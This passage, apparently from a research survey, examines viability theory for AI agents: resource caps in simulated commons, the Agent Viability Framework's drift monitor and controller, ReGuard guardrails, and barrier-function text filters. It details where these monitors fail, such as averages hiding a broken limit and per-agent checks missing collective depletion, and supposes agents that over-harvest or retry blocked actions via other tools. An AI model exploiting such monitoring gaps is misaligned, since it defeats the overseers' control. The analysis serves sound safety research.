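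A simple cap would have preserved some of these resources. GovSim's lake would have survived every run with every model under an enforced cap of 10 tons a month per agent. The energy reserve would have lasted at a ratio of 1.2 if each prosumer could draw at most 2.2 kWh a night. This is only 0.55 kWh less than each would otherwise need, and the prosumers could cover the difference by reducing flexible demand.

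A cap doesn't determine which agent should act or whose job should come first. The token-budget teams needed someone to rank the jobs, and the agents choosing between servers needed different assignments. If the specification includes finishing the work, the operator must also provide this coordination, for example through a lead agent, a published priority order or a scheduler that assigns each job to a server.

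## How has viability theory been applied to AI agents so far?

Most attempts to apply viability theory to AI agents deal with one agent at a time. The most direct is the Agent Viability Framework, which Germán Marín and Jatin Chaudhary proposed in *Governing What You Cannot Observe* in April 2026. It is meant for agents that take only permitted actions but whose behaviour gradually changes, for example after a model update. Other researchers have used barrier functions and reachability to filter what language models write or do.

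### The Agent Viability Framework

The framework's state describes an agent's recent behaviour, not a resource. It includes the mix of tools the agent has been using, the outcomes of its transactions, how far each has drifted from its usual pattern, and the thresholds now in force. The software measures drift in bits:

drift = Σ p(k) log₂(p(k)/q(k))

Here p(k) is the recent share of category k, and q(k) is its usual share. Suppose an agent's actions are usually 70 per cent searches, 20 per cent emails and 10 per cent file edits. If emails rise to 40 per cent and searches fall to 50 per cent, the drift is about 0.16 bits.

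Each limit then has a margin, which is 1 when the measured value is zero and negative once the limit is broken:

margin = (threshold − measured value) / threshold

With a threshold of 0.2 bits, the agent in the example has a margin of about 0.21. The framework has three such limits:

| Limit | What must stay below its threshold | Weight | Warning zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Drift in tool use or transaction outcomes, whichever is closer to its threshold | 0.5 | Margin of 0.3 or less |
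| Fairness | The largest gap between one group's rate of blocked requests and everyone else's | 0.3 | Margin of 0.05 or less |
| Stability | Signs of instability in the software that sets the drift thresholds | 0.2 | Margin of 0.5 or less |

The *Viability Index* is the weighted average of the three margins, each clipped to the range from −1 to 1. To predict when the agent will leave its limits, the software fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index and finds where the line reaches zero. For example, an index of 0.6 that falls by 0.017 a second would reach zero in about 35 seconds.

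An automatic controller responds when the index falls below 0.3, when the predicted time is too short, or when any margin reaches zero. It can tighten the thresholds or stop the agent, but it can never loosen a threshold. This rule keeps attackers from tricking the controller into relaxing its limits, but it also prevents the controller from correcting thresholds that it has tightened too much.

### What the index and the forecast miss

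A weighted average can hide a broken limit. If the safety margin is −0.1 and the other two margins are 0.9, the index is 0.40, well above the level that triggers a response. If the agent breaks the fairness limit while the other two margins are 1, the index never falls below 0.4, however badly the limit is broken. The smallest margin would be a better indicator because it is negative whenever any limit is broken. The Hamilton–Jacobi method uses the worst margin for the same reason.

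The forecast has the same weakness, because it predicts when the average will reach zero. If the safety margin is 0.2 and falls by 0.01 with each operation while the others stay at 0.9, the index is 0.55 and falls by 0.005 per operation. The forecast is then 110 operations, but the agent will break its safety limit after 20. In their own worked example, Marín and Chaudhary forecast 1,219 operations, although the agent will break one limit after about 181.

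Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative because, apart from estimation errors, it is never earlier than the true exit, but a cautious warning should err on the early side. They reply that the software also checks each limit separately. In the first example, the safety margin of 0.2 is already in its warning zone, so this check would flag the agent. However, the controller's standard response to these checks begins only when a margin reaches zero, unless an operator sets separate targets that trigger it sooner. They also suggest a separate forecast for each limit, which would correctly give 20 operations in this example.

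Straight-line forecasts are also inaccurate when decline accelerates. If the five agents in the lake take 20 units a round from a stock of 38, the stock falls to 36. A straight line through these two values predicts a stock of 20 after eight more rounds, but the stock actually falls below 20 after three. The framework includes a test for such curvature, but it runs only on request.

More fundamentally, the framework has no model of how the agent's state will respond to the controller's actions. Marín and Chaudhary leave this for future work. Without such a model, nobody can calculate which states lead to a constraint violation whatever the controller does, so the framework's "viability space" is a constraint set and not a viability kernel.

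### Does tightening the limits help?

Marín and Chaudhary present the controller's permitted responses as a regulation map:

R = {all thresholds no looser than the present ones} ∪ {stop}

In viability theory, a regulation map contains only actions that keep the system in the viability kernel. This one always allows the controller to leave the thresholds unchanged, even when the agent is about to break a limit, so it lists permitted actions without showing which are safe.

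Tightening a threshold shrinks the constraint set and so can never enlarge the kernel. If the operator's software lowers the drift threshold in the earlier example from 0.2 bits to 0.15, the agent's margin falls from 0.21 to about −0.05 even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The lower index can then trigger further tightening, until the controller reaches its tightest setting and stops the agent. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that tightening lowers the margin of an agent whose behaviour is stable, and accept this as an error on the safe side.

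They expect tightening to help indirectly, because the software will block more of the agent's actions, pushing its behaviour back towards the usual pattern. This may happen, but an agent that retries blocked actions or looks for other tools could drift further. Their argument holds only if tightening corrects the agent's behaviour faster than it drifts, which they have not tested. The paper reports no detection rates, false-alarm rates or comparisons with other systems.

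It does prove that the framework's viability kernel is never empty. The proof adds every stopped state to the constraint set. The controller can then let the agent run until it reaches a limit and stop it there, so some path always stays within the enlarged set. Marín and Chaudhary call this theorem "deliberately weak", since it does not show that an agent can keep working within its limits. The proof also assumes that the controller can stop the agent at the limit, but a system that runs in rounds can jump past it.

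### When is stopping safe?

Stopping an agent is safe if the limits still hold afterwards. An operator can check this by treating the stop like any other action and working out what happens next without the agent.

In the lake, any stock of 5 or more recovers if the agents stop fishing. But if people need at least 20 units a round from the agents' catch, stopping violates that minimum at once. The operator can make a stop safe by keeping a separate store of food. With 20 units in store, the agents can miss one round, during which a stock of 39 grows to 78. This lowers the smallest viable stock from 40 to 20. If a human crew needed three rounds to take over, the store would have to hold 60 units.

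The same applies to other services. Stopping agents to protect a shared token budget may cause them to miss deadlines, and may not protect the budget if their sub-agents keep running. In the Agent Viability Framework, a person takes over after a stop, but the framework doesn't model what happens next. An operator would need to add how long the handover takes and which services must continue in the meantime.

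*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that a guardrail, meaning software that checks an agent's actions, should be able to take over and choose a safe action as well as block a dangerous one. The paper gives the example of an AI system driving a car towards an obstacle at high speed, which would cause a crash by refusing to steer.

### Guardrails that look ahead

Pandya and colleagues define a safe set that is effectively a viability kernel, though they do not call it one. The state is the agent's internal summary of what it has observed and done. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small language model that learns from simulated failures how close the best policy would come to failure and which action that policy would take. It overrides the agent only when it predicts that the proposed action would make failure unavoidable.

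The ReGuard guardrail was tested on a simulated car that received descriptions of obstacles as text and could steer left, steer right or go straight. When each model steered the car itself, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77 per cent of runs, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85 per cent for a version of the guardrail that was given the car's exact position.

Another test shows why a guardrail has to recognise states from which failure can no longer be avoided. Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor to predict whether the very next move would cause a crash, and paired it with a recovery policy that drove well when it was always in control. The pair did little better than the unprotected agents, because the monitor often raised the alarm when a crash was already unavoidable. On its own, the same monitor had the lowest crash rate of all, but only because the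 simulation ended whenever it stopped the car, and counting every stop as a success can make almost any controller look safe.

In a shopping test of ReGuard, an agent has to bring a cart to \$50 or less but can remove at most five items before checkout. This problem is simple enough to solve exactly. With k removals left, a cart is viable if removing its k most expensive items brings the total to \$50 or less. Eight items at \$12 each are viable with four removals left but not with three. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. ReGuard's base model succeeded from five.

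ReGuard's learned safe set does not guarantee safety, because it includes states from which ReGuard's own recovery policy would fail. In the driving test, ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, so it caught only 56 per cent of the actions after which that policy would fail. ReGuard also needs a simulator that shows which actions lead to harm, and many agents' tasks have no such simulator.

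*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies a similar method to text. Its system reads a language model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes as it writes, and predicts whether the response will become offensive. On Llama 2 7B, one version flagged 98 per cent of the responses that would become offensive, but also about 25 per cent of the others.

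Karnik and Bansal's theory defines unsafe states as those from which no intervention can prevent harm, but in practice they calculate what happens when nobody intervenes. The states they classify as safe are therefore closer to the shelters of Heitzig and colleagues, which are safe without management, than to a viability kernel. Their results confirm that intervention can still prevent harm from many of the other states. Small changes to the hidden state turned 54 to 85 per cent of otherwise offensive responses into acceptable ones, depending on the model, though the changes usually made responses less relevant to the prompt. The same classifier supplied the training signal and judged the results, so the figures may overstate the improvement.

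### Barrier functions for text

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Their barrier function h comes from a classifier that scores a text as positive, neutral or negative. It is the positive score minus the larger of the other two. The filter allows a token only if

h(text with the token) ≥ (1 − α)h(text)

This is the barrier inequality for systems that run in rounds, with α in place of γ. If α = 1, the filter is an ordinary blacklist that rejects any token that would make h negative.

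In one experiment, Llama 3 8B continued one sentence about a researcher's prospects 100 times, adding up to 30 tokens each time. The blacklist rejected an average of 210 candidate tokens per text, compared with 138 for the barrier filter at α = 0.8 and 162 at α = 0.3. Both barrier filter settings were stricter than the blacklist, but they rejected fewer tokens overall because they kept the text away from the boundary, where more candidates would have crossed it.

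The filter controls the classifier's score, which can differ from a reader's judgment. One text that passed the blacklist describes the researcher's work as "too tiny". Miyaoka and Inoue also do not prove that a permitted token will always exist. Their later version, in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), is also an add-on that requires no retraining of the language model.

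Other work intervenes inside the model. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves, for an idealised model of text generation, that almost any reasonable safety score becomes a barrier function if the controller can change the first token's internal representation by any amount. A survey, *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), describes a result of this kind that holds for almost every choice of model weights. These results may not hold if the controller's choices are more limited.

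Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, use the same idealised model and add a safety margin. For example, if the toxicity score must stay below 0.5, the filter enforces a margin of 0.1, and its smooth approximation differs from the true classifier by at most 0.03, then the true score stays at or below 0.43. They emphasise that this guarantee covers the idealised model and the classifier's score, but not a deployed language model, which generates text in discrete steps and chooses its tokens partly at random. They also note that a result that holds for almost every choice of weights still has to be checked for the particular weights in use.

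*BarrierSteer* (2026) learns barrier functions from a model's hidden states and can combine several of them. Its guarantee holds only if the learned functions capture the intended safety property. *RBCBF* can return to an earlier point in a response and continue differently. This kind of recovery is possible only until somebody reads the text or an agent acts on it. If an agent has already caught fish, for example, revising the text does not put them back.

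Filters on actions are more useful for limiting how much of a shared resource an agent uses, which none of these text filters does. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes barrier filters that adjust a model's commands before a machine carries them out. The barrier function in these filters can depend on physical quantities such as speed or distance, which are easier to measure than harm in a text.

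### Using viability to define an agent

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses an exact viability kernel to define what counts as an agent. The system is a small artificial world with finitely many states. Each action requires a certain amount of budget, and the budget in the current state determines which actions are available. The deletion loop finds the kernel, counting only available actions.

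A non-empty kernel means that something in this world can persist. To count as an agent, it must also keep a stable identity and be able to influence its surroundings. Tsiokos measures influence in bits, where one bit means a reliable choice between two outcomes. Adding a skill that improves with learning raised the median influence from 0.73 to 1.34 bits. A system with only one available action correctly scored zero.

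Meeting this definition does not certify that a system is safe, because a non-empty kernel shows only that at least one state is viable, and an operator needs to know whether the current state is viable. Greater influence does not make an agent safer either. Tsiokos's most useful idea for operators is to include the budget in the state and allow only actions that the budget covers, which would also suit agents that use tokens.

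### No computed kernel for a group of language-model agents

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no computed viability kernel for a population of language-model agents. The searches combined terms for such agents with "viability kernel", "viability theory" and "reachability". They did not cover news or the wider web, so such a calculation may exist elsewhere.

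The closest result is *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026), which divides the states of simple model agents and their environment according to which agents survive. It treats dying as a process that happens while an agent is still within its limits, as in a doomed state. Peterlein's self-published draft, *The Viable Corridor*, studies limits on groups of competing agents, but only in simulations without language models.

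Marín and Chaudhary also list groups of agents as future work. They suggest starting with the states in which every agent is within its own limits, then adding terms for how the agents affect one another. Their framework monitors each agent separately, and they give it a low rating for covering failures that involve several agents working together.

Separate monitoring can miss a decline in the lake's stock. Suppose five agents have always taken 5 units each and continue to do so when the stock is 45. The stock falls to 40, 30 and then 10, which is too little for the next harvest. The measured drift stays at zero because no agent's behaviour has changed.
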